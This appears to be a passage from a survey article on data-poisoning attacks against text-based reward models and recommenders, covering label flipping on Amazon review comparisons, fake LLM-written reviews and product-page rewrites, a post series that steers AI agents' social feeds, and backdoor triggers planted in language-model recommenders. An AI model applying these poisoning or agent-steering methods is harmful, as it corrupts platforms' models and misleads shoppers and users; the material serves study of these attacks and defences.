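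Straight-line distance does little better in this example. If each text is a simple list of features, a text with only the complaint and a text with only the phrase are equally far from the target, since each lacks one of its features. There are 1,800 losing texts with the complaint and 30 with the phrase, so an attacker breaking ties at random would waste nearly every flip. Exact ties are unlikely in real embeddings, which contain much more detail, but distance alone still doesn't measure how many honest comparisons the flips have to outweigh. The gradient method gets that information from the Hessian.

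Researchers had already noticed this kind of problem in attacks on rankings without text. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) studies attacks on methods that combine pairwise comparisons into a single ranking. In one simple strategy, the attacker adds comparisons that agree with the order they want and removes those that disagree. The paper criticises such strategies because the attacker doesn't predict how the ranking method will respond or consider which comparisons are missing.

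Rank-by-distance still did well in practice. In the robot tasks, which have few inputs, it worked about as well for promotion as the gradient method at budgets of 1% to 5%, but the gradient method did better with more flips. In video games, where the inputs are images, the best versions of the two performed about equally. On the Amazon comments, rank-by-distance was clearly better against a neural network. This is likely because the gradient method has to simplify long inputs so heavily that it loses the advantage of its more careful calculation.

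In most of these tests, the attacker can see every comparison. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only part of the data, and found that success fell fairly slowly as the attackers saw less of it. They ran these tests on the robot and video-game tasks, so the results don't show how well an attacker with partial access to a shop's reviews would do.

### What the theorem guarantees

Both methods choose which labels to flip using the data the attacker has, but the attacker wants the target to outscore texts that may not be in that data. Flips that work against the texts in that data could therefore fail against others. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about this risk.

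If the sample is large enough, then with high probability the best result that any allowed set of flips can achieve on the sample will fall short of the best result on the whole population by no more than a chosen margin. The number of texts required grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks and the model gets more complex. The printed inequality compares only these two best results, but the learning theory behind the proof supports the more useful conclusion that the plan that works best on the sample will also work nearly as well as possible on new texts.

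The required sample size is

N = (64/ε²) × (2(d + 1) ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

where ε is the margin, γ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and d measures the complexity of the family of reward models. For a linear model on 768-number embeddings, d is 768. With a margin of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula asks for about 47 million texts. Cutting the embeddings to 20 numbers lowers this to about 1.3 million. The Amazon training set had 4,500 pairs, or at most 9,000 different texts. The theorem therefore supports the general approach but guarantees nothing useful at the scale of the experiment. Bounds of this type are usually very cautious, and an attack may well carry over to new texts with far less data.

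The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- The sampled texts are random draws from the same population as the texts the target will compete with. A shop whose stock or customers change would break this condition.
- The possible reward models form what mathematicians call a vector space of limited dimension, in which adding two models gives another model of the same family. Linear models meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't.
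- Training finds parameters that minimise the loss. If several sets of parameters do so equally well, the proof lets the attacker count the most favourable one, although the platform's training might end at another.

Above all, the theorem assumes the attacker has the best set of flips but does not show how to find it. Neither the gradient method nor rank-by-distance is proven to find the best set, or even one close to it. The success rates in the experiments are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker with the same budget could achieve.

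### How hard is it to find the best flips?

Theory on this question came later. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analysed attackers who add new comparisons, and listed label flipping as future work. Two groups have since studied label flipping for chatbots, but parts of their mathematics apply to any linear reward model fitted to comparisons.

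Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that flipping a label in such a model shifts the slope of the loss by the winner's features minus the loser's, whatever the model's current weights. The attacker can therefore start from the weights they want and work out the flips needed. With the phrase's weight at +2.20, the kettle model predicts 36 wins out of 40, but the honest data contains only 10. Each flip adds one win, so the attacker needs 26 flips.

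With many overlapping features, the attacker must find a few records whose shifts add up to a required total. Yang and colleagues note that even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Their quicker method repeatedly picks the record whose shift best matches the part of the total still missing. They prove that it finds the right labels to flip if the records' shifts point in sufficiently different directions.

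That condition is strict. In a test on artificial data, the proof covered attacks of up to three flips, although the method continued to work well beyond that. On a set of 50 real comparisons in which the researchers had planted a seven-flip solution, the method found all seven flips in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Reviews of similar products often share words, so their shifts probably overlap a good deal, and the proof may rarely apply to them.

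Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few flips could produce a given reward model. When there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can produce exactly the same model, so the attacker can choose the smallest. To make the search manageable, they allowed fractional labels, much as Wu and colleagues did, and then rounded the result. The method can also take the flips chosen by any other attack and look for a smaller set with the same effect.

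Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make chatbots write longer answers. With 160,800 comparisons, the method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, though the attack also lost some of its effect. With a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which left fewer training records than features, it didn't reduce the number of flips. They also prove that adding features to a model can't reduce the number of flips needed to reach a particular target model, as long as the embeddings stay fixed during training. A richer text encoder might therefore increase the number of flips some attacks need.

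Both groups also derive the minimum number of flips an attack needs, and Yang and colleagues give tests that can rule out every attack within a certain budget. A platform could use such a test to show that an attacker can't force its model into one particular state. But this isn't enough to protect a product's rank, because an attacker who wants to promote a kettle can aim for any of the many models that place it near the top.

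## How well did label flipping work on Amazon reviews?

Wu and colleagues tested both ways of choosing labels on real Amazon comments. When the reward model was a neural network, reversing 5% of the labels moved the lowest-scored comment to the top of the ranking. With a simpler linear model, the attacker had to reverse 10%.

The data consisted of the Home and Kitchen comments described earlier, paired by star rating and represented as BERT embeddings, with 4,500 pairs for training and 500 for testing. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment five times, collecting new data each time, and averaged the results.

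Unlike the linear model, the three-layer neural network can learn interactions between the numbers in an embedding. After training on honest labels, the linear model predicted the winner in 91.5% of test pairs and the network in 92.3%. Both figures are high, probably because people who give five stars usually write positive reviews. A model can do well by telling praise from complaints, without learning much about which products people want.

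The promotion attacks targeted the comment that the honestly trained model scored lowest, and the demotion attacks targeted the one it scored highest. Wu and colleagues chose these extremes because they are the hardest cases. A seller's target would probably be less extreme and might need fewer flips. In their 2026 analysis of label flipping in linear models, Yang and colleagues note that an attack is generally easier when the attacker's desired model is close to the honestly trained one, though the difficulty also depends on which comparisons the attacker can flip.

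### What the attacks achieved

Wu and colleagues define the success rate for promotion as the chance that the target scores at least as high as a randomly drawn comment, and for demotion as the chance that it scores lower. Against the network, the best attack had a success rate of 60–70% with a budget of 1% (45 flipped labels) and 100% with a budget of 5% (225 labels). Promotion and demotion worked about equally well.

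| | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs, no attack | 92.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs, no attack | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Budget needed for 100% success | 10% (450 labels) | 5% (225 labels) |
| More effective method | Gradient, by a small margin | Rank-by-distance, by a large margin |
| Better distance measure | Between BERT embeddings | Between BERT embeddings |
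| Loss of test accuracy under attack | Small | Small |

Rank-by-distance, one of the simplest attacks, was the most effective against the network when it used the distance between BERT embeddings. It worked much less well when it used the difference between the comments' scores.

The gradient method was at a disadvantage against the network. Conjugate gradients, the shortcut that avoids inverting the Hessian, took about five hours for a single attack. Compressing the embeddings to 20 numbers worked fairly well but discarded information. The linear model is much easier to analyse because its Hessian has only about 590,000 entries with standard 768-number embeddings, so the attacker has less need to simplify it.

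The gradient method also did better against the linear model when it started from a model already trained on clean data than when it averaged over random starts, especially for demotion. In the robot tasks, the pre-trained version had almost always failed. The results probably differ because a linear model usually has a single best fit, so the attacker's copy reaches the same fit as the platform's model, while a neural network can reach many different ones.

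Test accuracy fell only slightly in all these attacks, but this is weak evidence that the model otherwise worked normally, because a small drop could hide a complete reversal of its preferences for the comments most like the target. At a 5% budget, rank-by-distance reverses the 5% of training pairs whose losing comments are closest to the target. About 25 of the 500 test pairs should have a losing comment in the same region. If the model now preferred all of those comments and changed nowhere else, its accuracy would fall by at most about five percentage points. At a 1% budget, the fall would be about one point.

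A platform might not see even that drop. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test data, whereas a platform would probably test its model on part of the data it had collected, including some of the attacker's labels. Predictions that matched those labels would then count as correct.

The results were similar when the attacker promoted the five lowest-scored comments or demoted the five highest-scored ones. The lowest-scored comments are probably similar to each other, so a flip that helps one may help the rest. A seller with five unrelated products might have to divide the label flips among them, and this test doesn't show how well that would work.

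### What the success rate means for a ranking

This success rate differs from the hit ratio, which measures how many users see the target in their recommendations. In a ranking of 10,000 comments, a target that outscores 65% of the others is in about 3,500th place. It has risen a long way from the bottom, but a shopper who sees only the top ten would not see it.

The 60–70% figure is also an average over five runs with different data. It could mean that each target overtook about two-thirds of the other comments, or that three targets reached the top while the other two hardly moved. An attacker would much prefer the second outcome, because it offers a good chance of appearing on the first page.

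A success rate of 100% is much more useful to an attacker, but it doesn't guarantee that the target will appear at the top of a large catalogue. The 500 test pairs contain at most 1,000 different comments. A target that outranks all of them could still rank below one in every 5,000 comments, which would put 200 comments ahead of it in a collection of a million.

### Why was the network easier to manipulate?

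Wu and colleagues did not test why the network needed only half as many flips, but memorisation may be the reason. The network predicted every training pair correctly, while the linear model got 7.7% of them (about 350) wrong. Yet the network was only 0.8 percentage points more accurate on new pairs, so much of its closer fit was probably memorisation. A model that can memorise genuine labels can also memorise flipped ones. If this is the reason, stopping training before the network fits every label should make it harder to attack.

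The two models also differ in how much changing one comment's score affects the others. A linear model scores every comment with the same weights, one for each number in the embedding. To raise the target's score, the attacker has to change weights that thousands of honest comparisons help to determine. A neural network can raise the scores of comments near the target while leaving distant ones almost unchanged. This would explain why flipping the nearest comparisons worked so well against the network.

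Theory on chatbot training is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Yang and colleagues show that in a linear model, each flipped label can shift the slope of the training loss by only a limited amount, so moving the model further from what it would learn from unflipped data takes more flips. In more general models, the effect of a flip also depends on the model's current parameters, and this simple limit no longer applies.

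Kusaka and colleagues compare reward models with fixed embeddings to reward models that adjust their embeddings during training. The Amazon network resembles the second kind, because its hidden layers learn from the labels how to transform the BERT embeddings. Kusaka and colleagues find that adjustable embeddings can't raise the minimum number of flips needed for a given target model, and could greatly lower it. But in their proof, an attack succeeds if training could end at the attacker's model, even if it could also end at a different one.

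Results from other tasks suggest that the data matters as much as the type of model. The robot and video-game tasks also used neural networks, and most of them were harder to attack than the Amazon comments. In two of the three robot tasks, the success rate was just over 50% with a budget of 10%. A chatbot reward model was far easier to attack, with a 100% success rate on a budget of 0.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many identical responses in the chatbot data, which give an attacker plenty of comparisons involving a response very close to the target. Amazon comments probably fall in between, since customers often make the same complaint in slightly different words.

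In this experiment, the linear model resisted poisoning better and was only 0.8 points less accurate, a difference of four pairs in a test set of 500. The loss of accuracy might be larger on a harder task, where a linear model could miss more of what people want. The comparison also depends on the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried, and a better attack on the linear model might narrow the gap in resistance.

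### How much would carry over to a real shop?

The experiment ranks comments, but a shop mainly ranks products. If a shop scored each kettle by the average score of its comments, raising one comment's score by 10 points would add 0.05 points to the score of a kettle with 200 comments and 3.3 points to that of a kettle with three. New products would again be the easiest to promote. The attack would apply more directly if a shop used the reward model to decide which reviews to show first. A seller could then push down a detailed warning about a leaking kettle without changing the kettle's place in the search results.

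The reward model also gives each comment one score for everybody, so a successful attack affects every shopper. A personalised recommender has to predict that a particular person will like the target. *IndirectAD* (2025) attacked such recommenders by using a second item as a bridge between users and the target. Against a matrix factorisation model, with a poisoning ratio of 0.1% and a randomly chosen group of users, its hit ratio was 0.4% for lists of 20, compared with zero for an older injection attack. IndirectAD did better with users who had similar tastes. These figures suggest that the 100% success rate on Amazon comments is a poor guide to how many people an attacker could reach on a personalised site, although they don't isolate the effect of personalisation, because they come from a different attack with a smaller poisoning budget.

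Wu and colleagues also let the attacker see all 4,500 comparisons and flip any of them. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on attacks against recommenders that train partly on users' devices, says it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the complete interaction history. The assumption is more reasonable for reviews, because anyone can read the comments and star ratings. But an outsider wouldn't know which comments the platform had paired.

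Limited control could be a bigger problem for the attacker than limited knowledge. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the data has 450 comparisons to choose from. To use a budget of 45 flips, they would have to flip a tenth of those, including many that are much less like the target than the closest 45 in the full dataset. Wu and colleagues didn't test partial access on the Amazon data.

Flipping labels in the Amazon data would also be hard for an outsider, who would have to change ratings that customers had already given, perhaps by taking over their accounts or paying them. Opening new accounts and adding ratings is easier, but each added rating may have less effect than a flipped one.

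In the previous section's kettle example, flipping 26 labels changed the record of "gooseneck spout" from 10 wins and 30 losses to 36 wins and 4 losses, which gave the attacker the nine wins per loss they needed. An attacker who can only add comparisons can't remove the 30 losses, so the phrase needs 270 wins. That takes 260 new comparisons, ten times the number of flips. Yang and colleagues cite a related theoretical finding about chatbot training, that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. An attacker who also writes the new comments could instead use a phrase that no honest comparison contains.

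It is also unclear what a 1% budget would mean on a site with millions of reviews. If the kettle shop had a thousand times as many comparisons of every kind, the attacker would need 26,000 flips, still 0.58% of the data. If the shop instead added a million comparisons unrelated to kettles, 26 flips would still be enough, or about 0.003% of the data. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack would be.

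Most of these differences suggest that the experiment overstates what an outsider could do to a real shop. But it may also understate this, because it used the hardest targets and neither attack method is sure to find the best flips. The experiment shows that a small number of well-chosen false preferences can control a text-based reward model, but not how many an attacker would need on a live site.

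### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published a replication. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of label flipping on product reviews, on reward models that learn individual tastes, or on recommenders trained directly on preferences. The evidence for reviews therefore comes from one experiment with five runs of 5,000 pairs each.

Follow-up research has mainly been on chatbots. Kusaka and colleagues used artificial data and chatbot preferences, and Yang and colleagues took their real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In October 2026, the same group (Yang, Xu and Lai) published *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, in which they tested defences on three preference datasets for language models. None of the three consists of product reviews.

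Research on personalised reward models is related to this question but doesn't answer it. Some of these models read a few examples of a user's past preferences before they predict the next one. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reversed the labels in those examples and measured how often the prediction changed. This was a test of whether the model was using the examples, so a change was the desired result. But the same sensitivity could let an attacker who tampered with a user's stored preferences change the model's predictions without poisoning its training.

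The closest recent experiment on recommenders is in *AlignPoison*, where the attacker adds invented histories to the training data of models that generate item codes. The attacker first queries the clean recommender to find promising sequences of items, then divides the fake histories among them according to how likely real users are to produce each sequence and how well the attack should work on it. This accounts for how many people the attack will reach, which the success rate in the Amazon experiment doesn't measure. But the fake histories consist of purchases and clicks, so the experiment gives little evidence about what false preferences between pieces of text would do.

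## What can an attacker achieve by writing reviews or product descriptions?

An outsider can post a review, and a seller can reword a product page, without taking over anyone else's account, so writing text is a more realistic attack than flipping other people's labels. In experiments, a single fake review has raised predicted ratings by as much as 0.4 stars. But there is much less evidence that such attacks get a product shown to many more people.

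### How one review changes a prediction

In a simple text-based recommender, the user's reviews (s) and the item's reviews (t) affect the predicted rating through the term s·t. Suppose t is the average of the embeddings of the item's n reviews. A new review with embedding e changes it to

new t = t + (e − t) / (n + 1)

which changes the predicted rating by s·(e − t) / (n + 1). The attacker therefore wants a text that differs from the existing reviews in a direction that matches many users' profiles. Because of the division by n + 1, products with few reviews are again the easiest to promote.

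Real systems often do more than average an item's reviews. DeepCoNN, an early neural design, joins all of an item's reviews into one document and all of a user's reviews into another, then runs both through a network that detects short word patterns. Networks of this type usually keep only the strongest match for each pattern, so one phrase that matches strongly can affect the prediction even among hundreds of reviews. Other designs learn to give some reviews more weight than others.

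If the platform also retrains the model, the model is trained to predict the fake review's star rating too, which can change the lists p and q and the text encoder as well as t.

### Fake customers who write reviews

A fake profile that includes reviews can influence training through both its ratings and its words. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, Agent4SR. A later version, published as *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), calls it AgentSA.

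A language model plays each fake customer. It starts from the target's title and category and invents a person who would plausibly like the product, with an age, a job, interests and shopping habits. A second query checks whether this person would want the target, and the model then selects a varied group of these candidates. Each fake customer gives the target the top rating and a positive review. It also browses batches of other products, picks some that suit its personality, and rates and reviews them consistently with its earlier reviews.

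The main technique is to have the language model identify features that each of those other products shares with the target and mention them in that product's review. The recommender may then predict that a shopper who likes the other product would enjoy the target. In a ratings-only system, an attacker can link two products only by having the same accounts rate both.

Gu and colleagues tested this on three Amazon datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the customers. They added enough fake users to equal 5% of the number of real users, and promoted ten randomly chosen products. The attacker needed no access to the ratings table or the recommender's design. Two of the recommenders used only ratings, and two combined reviews with learned identities. The table gives hit ratios for lists of ten.

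| | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 3,441 | 2,700 | 880 |
| Fake users | 172 | 135 | 44 |
| AgentSA, two ratings-only models | 18.91% and 5.48% | 6.18% and 2.25% | 9.34% and 18.85% |
| AgentSA, two models that use reviews | 1.12% and 0.63% | 0.32% and 0.31% | 2.69% and 2.10% |
| Best older attack, same two models that use reviews | 0.74% and 0.57% | 0.28% and 0.33% | 2.32% and 2.05% |
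| Average product in the catalogue | 0.28% | 0.32% | 1.92% |

The last row shows the average product's hit ratio, which is ten divided by the number of products because every list has ten places. Gu and colleagues don't report hit ratios before the attack, so this average is a useful comparison. Against the models that use reviews, the attack left the targeted car products with about the average hit ratio, and pet supplies only slightly above it. Most targets probably started below average, because popular products take up many of the places, so the attack may still have helped them. The attack succeeded most clearly with books, where 172 fake customers got a target into the top ten of about 39 real customers.

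The models that used reviews were much harder to manipulate than the models that used only ratings. This is consistent with the long-held hope that combining ratings with other information would make a recommender more robust, but the models also differ in other ways.

Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On the book data, replacing the written reviews with random numbers reduced the hit ratio from 1.12% to 0.72% in one model and from 0.63% to 0.58% in the other. Keeping the reviews but leaving out the target's features gave 0.78% and 0.56%. Well-written fake reviews therefore added almost nothing unless they included the target's features. Giving the fake customers random personalities weakened the attack at least as much as leaving out those features.

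The attack worked better for unpopular products, which agrees with two decades of work on fake ratings. People who had rated few items were also more likely to see the target, probably for the same reason, a shortage of genuine data.

An attacker with some access to the platform's data can plan more carefully. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, describe a system called RAGAN for an attacker who sees part of the training data but knows nothing about the recommender's design. One component learns rating patterns and has a language model write matching reviews, using retrieved genuine reviews as examples. A stand-in recommender that reads reviews estimates how well the fake profiles promote the target, and a stand-in detector tries to pick them out. The attacker then looks for the profiles that minimise

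λ × (failure to promote the target) + (1 − λ) × (ease of detection)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about promotion compared with staying hidden. This is the same two-level problem that researchers had posed for star ratings, with text added and both stand-ins refitted as the fake profiles change. Yang and colleagues report that RAGAN beat earlier attacks both at promoting items on unfamiliar recommenders and at avoiding detection. They blame the weakness of their own previous attack, R-Trojan, partly on its use of GPT-2, an older language model that wrote repetitive and sometimes illogical reviews.

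### A single review with no retraining

Individual reviews had their largest effects in an experiment that did not train the recommenders on them. In *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation*, Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the recommenders on genuine data, then added one fake review to an item and measured how much its predicted rating rose among users who had not rated it. A fake review can affect predictions without retraining because many recommenders read an item's current reviews each time they make a prediction, to take account of recent news about the item.

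The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write reviews. The model tries many reviews and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. The reward is the sum of three scores, which measure how much the review raises the item's predicted rating, how fluent it is, and how much it overlaps with the item's genuine reviews. The training also encourages the model to mention specific product attributes.

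Chiang and colleagues tested the generated reviews on 500 items from each of four datasets, three from Amazon and one from the review site Yelp. For comparison, they also repeated one of each item's existing five-star reviews.

| Recommender | What it reads | Rise from a copied five-star review | Rise from a generated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | Reviews only | 0.01–0.03 stars | 0.23–0.43 stars |
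| NRCMA | Reviews and learned identities | 0.02–0.03 stars | 0.05–0.09 stars |
| RMG | Reviews, learned identities and a graph of who rated what | 0.01–0.02 stars | 0.04–0.19 stars |

Real praise barely changed the predictions. The generated reviews did better because the language model had learned which words affected each recommender's predictions, and these may not be the words that would persuade a person. Recommenders with learned identities were more resistant, since a new review can't change those identities until the platform retrains. This also makes them slower to react when honest customers discover a fault.

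Making the reviews readable reduced their effect. For one office product, a model rewarded only for raising the predicted rating produced an unreadable string of praise that raised it by 0.53 stars. Adding the other goals cut the gain to 0.24. Fifty-three volunteers rated the readable reviews about as fluent as genuine five-star reviews (4.03 against 4.00 out of five) and more informative (3.98 against 3.47).

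Chiang and colleagues measured predicted ratings rather than recommendation lists, so we don't know how many more people would see the item. A rise of 0.4 stars could move a product far up a list if many competitors have similar predicted ratings. The attacker also has to query the recommender throughout training. Yang and colleagues consider this impractical against most real systems, which don't give outsiders that much feedback.

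### Rewriting the product page

A seller can also edit a product's own title or description. This is usually a test-time attack, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The seller doesn't have to wait for the platform to retrain, and the platform can undo the attack by restoring the old text. But a poisoned model can keep ranking items wrongly after the platform deletes the fake data, until someone retrains or repairs it.

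Some papers call both attacks poisoning, especially papers on retrieval-based recommenders. These systems search a database of item descriptions for good matches, then have a language model rank the results. A seller who changes a description corrupts the database but not the training data. *Poison-RAG* (2025), which studied altered item tags, uses "data poisoning" in this broader sense.

Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*. They write that the system "reindexes or retrains" after the edits. Reindexing recomputes the descriptions' embeddings without changing the model that produces them.

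Nazary and colleagues instructed a language model to change up to a tenth of the words in film descriptions. It added emotional language, phrases borrowed from films of the opposite popularity, or both. They tried to promote unpopular films and demote popular ones, using either an OpenAI model or the open-source text encoder Sentence Transformer.

They conclude that small edits can reliably move films in either direction, but their results support only part of this. Eight of nine promotion tests improved the targets' average position with the OpenAI model, but eight of nine worsened it with Sentence Transformer. In one of the OpenAI tests, making both kinds of edit moved the average from 7.0 to 4.7. Attempts to demote popular films mostly had the opposite effect, improving their average position in 16 of 18 tests across the two models.

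Average position may also be a poor measure of exposure here. The final list has only 20 places, and an average of 7 for unpopular films suggests that the calculation leaves out films that didn't make the list. If so, an edit that moved several more films onto the bottom of the list would make the average worse even though more users were shown those films.

Popular films may have moved up the rankings because fresh, vivid wording matched more users' interests, even when it was meant to put people off. An embedding reflects what a text is about at least as much as whether it is favourable. Demoting a rival's product is also a less realistic use of this attack than promoting one's own, because the seller would need access to the rival's product page.

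### Are text edits enough on their own?

In 2024, several groups reported that rewording an item's text could be a very effective way to promote it. Jinghao Zhang and colleagues, in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, found that changing an item's text at test time greatly increased its exposure on four recommenders built on language models. The TextSimu attack rewrote descriptions to resemble those of popular items. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* reported that sellers could raise their products' rankings with rewritten descriptions that human readers still found realistic.

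Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* that text edits alone do little for products with few buyers, and that an attacker should combine these edits with fake purchase histories. Their attack, PUDA, targets a language model that reads the titles in a user's history and predicts the next item.

The attacker sees 20% of the platform's interaction data and can make a limited number of queries. They don't know the recommender's design or its prompt, the hidden instructions that the platform gives the language model. PUDA has three stages:

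1. A language model proposes possible prompts, then repeatedly combines and alters the ones that best predict users' next choices. The attacker uses the winning prompt to train a smaller stand-in recommender.
2. Another language model rewrites the target's title in the style of items that are popular or that the stand-in often recommends. It has to keep the meaning close to the original.
3. The attacker uses the stand-in to build purchase histories that connect the target with popular items while resembling real users' histories.

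Zhao and colleagues chose five of the least popular items in each of three datasets and added fake users equal to 2% of the number of real users. They compared PUDA with four general-purpose text attacks, which replace words, add typos or insert punctuation. They ran each text attack alone and with random fake histories. The figures below are hit ratios for lists of 50. The two middle rows show the best result from any of the four text attacks.

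| | Beauty products | Books | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.032% | 0% | 0.084% |
| Best text attack alone | 0.032% | 0.066% | 0.127% |
| Best text attack with random fake histories | 0.045% | 0.056% | 0.147% |
| PUDA | 0.093% | 0.066% | 0.164% |
| Average item in the catalogue | 0.092% | 1.23% | 0.156% |

PUDA nearly tripled the targets' exposure on beauty products and doubled it on games. On books, simple punctuation changes raised exposure as much as PUDA did, without any fake users. On games, the best text attack alone produced just over half of PUDA's gain. Text edits failed only on beauty products, where three of the four lowered the hit ratio.

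Even PUDA reached few people. If the hit ratio counts individual users, about 805 fake accounts got a target beauty product recommended to about 25 more people, about 600 got a game recommended to 24 more, and about 120 got a book recommended to four more. PUDA raised some of the least popular beauty products and games to roughly the exposure of an average item, which could be useful to a seller with no sales.

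These results don't contradict the 2024 findings, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- **Timing.** Zhang and colleagues edited titles after training. Zhao and colleagues trained the recommender on the edited titles, even in the tests they describe as text-only. A retrained model can learn that an item with an attractive new title still has hardly any buyers, which may cancel out some of the benefit.
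- **Type of edit.** Zhao and colleagues ran their text attacks with software that Zhang and colleagues had released. But they didn't test the language-model rewrites from that work, or TextSimu. Their results show that crude edits are weak, and tell us little about skilful ones.
- **Measure.** An item that almost nobody sees can gain a lot of exposure in relative terms while remaining almost invisible. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe one improvement as about 3.9-fold, although the target still appeared in fewer than one list in a thousand.
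- **Attacker's knowledge.** Zhao and colleagues say that earlier studies usually gave the attacker access to the recommender or its prompt. Their own attacker has to work these out, which makes a weaker result more likely.

Zhao and colleagues also tested PUDA with different numbers of fake users. Adding more increased the targets' exposure, but the targets got some exposure even with no fake users. Zhao and colleagues don't say how much of that exposure came from the new titles, and some targets already appeared in a few lists before any attack. The most useful missing test would measure the effect of a good rewrite on its own, using the same recommender before and after retraining.

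### Steering a feed through an account's likes

On a social network, an attacker can change what a recommender shows someone by publishing new posts, without retraining the recommender or editing existing text. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied this for accounts run by AI agents, which are language models that browse and react to posts on a person's behalf. The attacker publishes a series of posts that gradually move away from the account owner's interests. When the agent likes the early posts, the recommender starts to favour the later ones.

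Their recommender comes from OASIS, a social network simulator, and scores each post as

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

Each similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The simulator picks the 100 highest-scoring posts and shows the agent ten of them at random.

The attacker's first posts have to match the profile closely enough to reach the top 100 on their own. Later posts match it less well but resemble the posts just before them, so each like raises the score of the next group. This works only up to a point. Suppose the agent's recent likes are all posts from the attacker's final group. If those posts are nearly identical, the bracket in the formula is about 2 for any other post in the group, which gives it a score of 2σ, where σ is its similarity to the profile. An ordinary post at the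 edge of the top 100, with similarity c, scores about c(1 + cσ), provided that ordinary posts are spread evenly around the profile. The attacker's posts stay in the feed if 2σ is at least as large, which means

σ ≥ c / (2 − c²)

If c is 0.8, the final posts need a similarity of only 0.59. Without the likes, they would need 0.8.

Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 50 user profiles. For each user, they added 200 attack posts in five groups to a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts and let the agent browse for 400 rounds. The attacker knew the user's public biography but not which language model ran the account, and published all the attack posts at the start.

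With each of six language models, posts from the final group eventually filled half the feed. On average, this first happened between rounds 179 and 247. Of the 200 attack posts, 48 to 68 became candidates for the feed only because of the likes, since they were not similar enough to the profile to qualify otherwise. The agents liked 32 to 57 of these. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, behaved similarly.

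The attack worked even though its posts weren't unusually appealing. GPT-5.4-nano liked between 9.0% and 13.7% of them, depending on their style, compared with 12.3% of the closest-matching ordinary posts. The gradual series was less necessary than the theory suggests. When the attacker published only the final group, 40 of the 50 users still saw some of it, because likes for similar ordinary posts also raised its score. All 50 users saw some of it when the attacker published two or more groups.

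The simulation may exaggerate the effect because it removes each post from the pool once the agent has liked it. At about one like per round, the agent would use up around 200 of its best matches by round 200, so weaker matches would enter the feed even without an attack. But the likes themselves also seem to have an effect, because the later groups appeared sooner when Xing and colleagues gave likes more weight in the score.

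The simulator also left out other users' reactions and the age of posts, and the attack posts made up about 9% of the pool. On a real network, the attacker would compete with far more posts about the same interests, and with newer ones every hour. The account's habits also matter. The attack worked sooner on an agent told to prefer posts like those it had already liked, while an agent told to look for variety saw and liked far fewer of the attacker's posts.

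## What happens when the recommender is itself a language model?

A recommender built on a language model can take product titles as ordinary text and output another title as its recommendation. An attacker can exploit this by training it to follow a false rule about words, such as always choosing the product with "Ethereal" in its title. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) planted rules like this using 1% of the training data, and the recommender then chose the marked item in at least 95% of tests. Recommenders that don't take titles as input are open to a similar attack.

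### How a language model learns to recommend

A developer takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on the platform's records, which is called fine-tuning. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. The prompt in each training example lists the items a user has bought or watched, followed by a set of candidates and an instruction to name the next item. The answer is the title of the item the user chose.

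In a kettle shop, the prompt might say that a customer bought a toaster and a teapot, and offer a desk lamp, a steel kettle and a garden hose. The answer would be "steel kettle". A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to increase

Σ log P(next token of the title, given the prompt and the title so far)

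over all the examples. If the model gives "steel" a probability of 0.5 and then "kettle" 0.8, the whole title has a probability of 0.4.

A conventional recommender learns about each product mostly from that product's own records. A language model that knows products only by their titles uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one title affects how it recommends other products whose titles share the same words. This helps it recommend new products, but it also lets an attacker poison the data with one set of products and later promote different ones.

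Ning and colleagues attacked two designs, LLaRA and TALLRec. LLaRA picks a title from a list, and its prompt also includes each item's embedding from a conventional recommender. TALLRec receives lists of items that a user liked and disliked, and answers yes or no when asked whether the user will like another item.

### Training on chosen and rejected items

Fine-tuning on chosen titles makes little use of what people passed over, so some developers add a second stage, preference optimisation, borrowed from chatbot training. A chatbot's training record contains a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. In a recommender's record, the better reply is the item the user chose and the worse one is an item they didn't choose.

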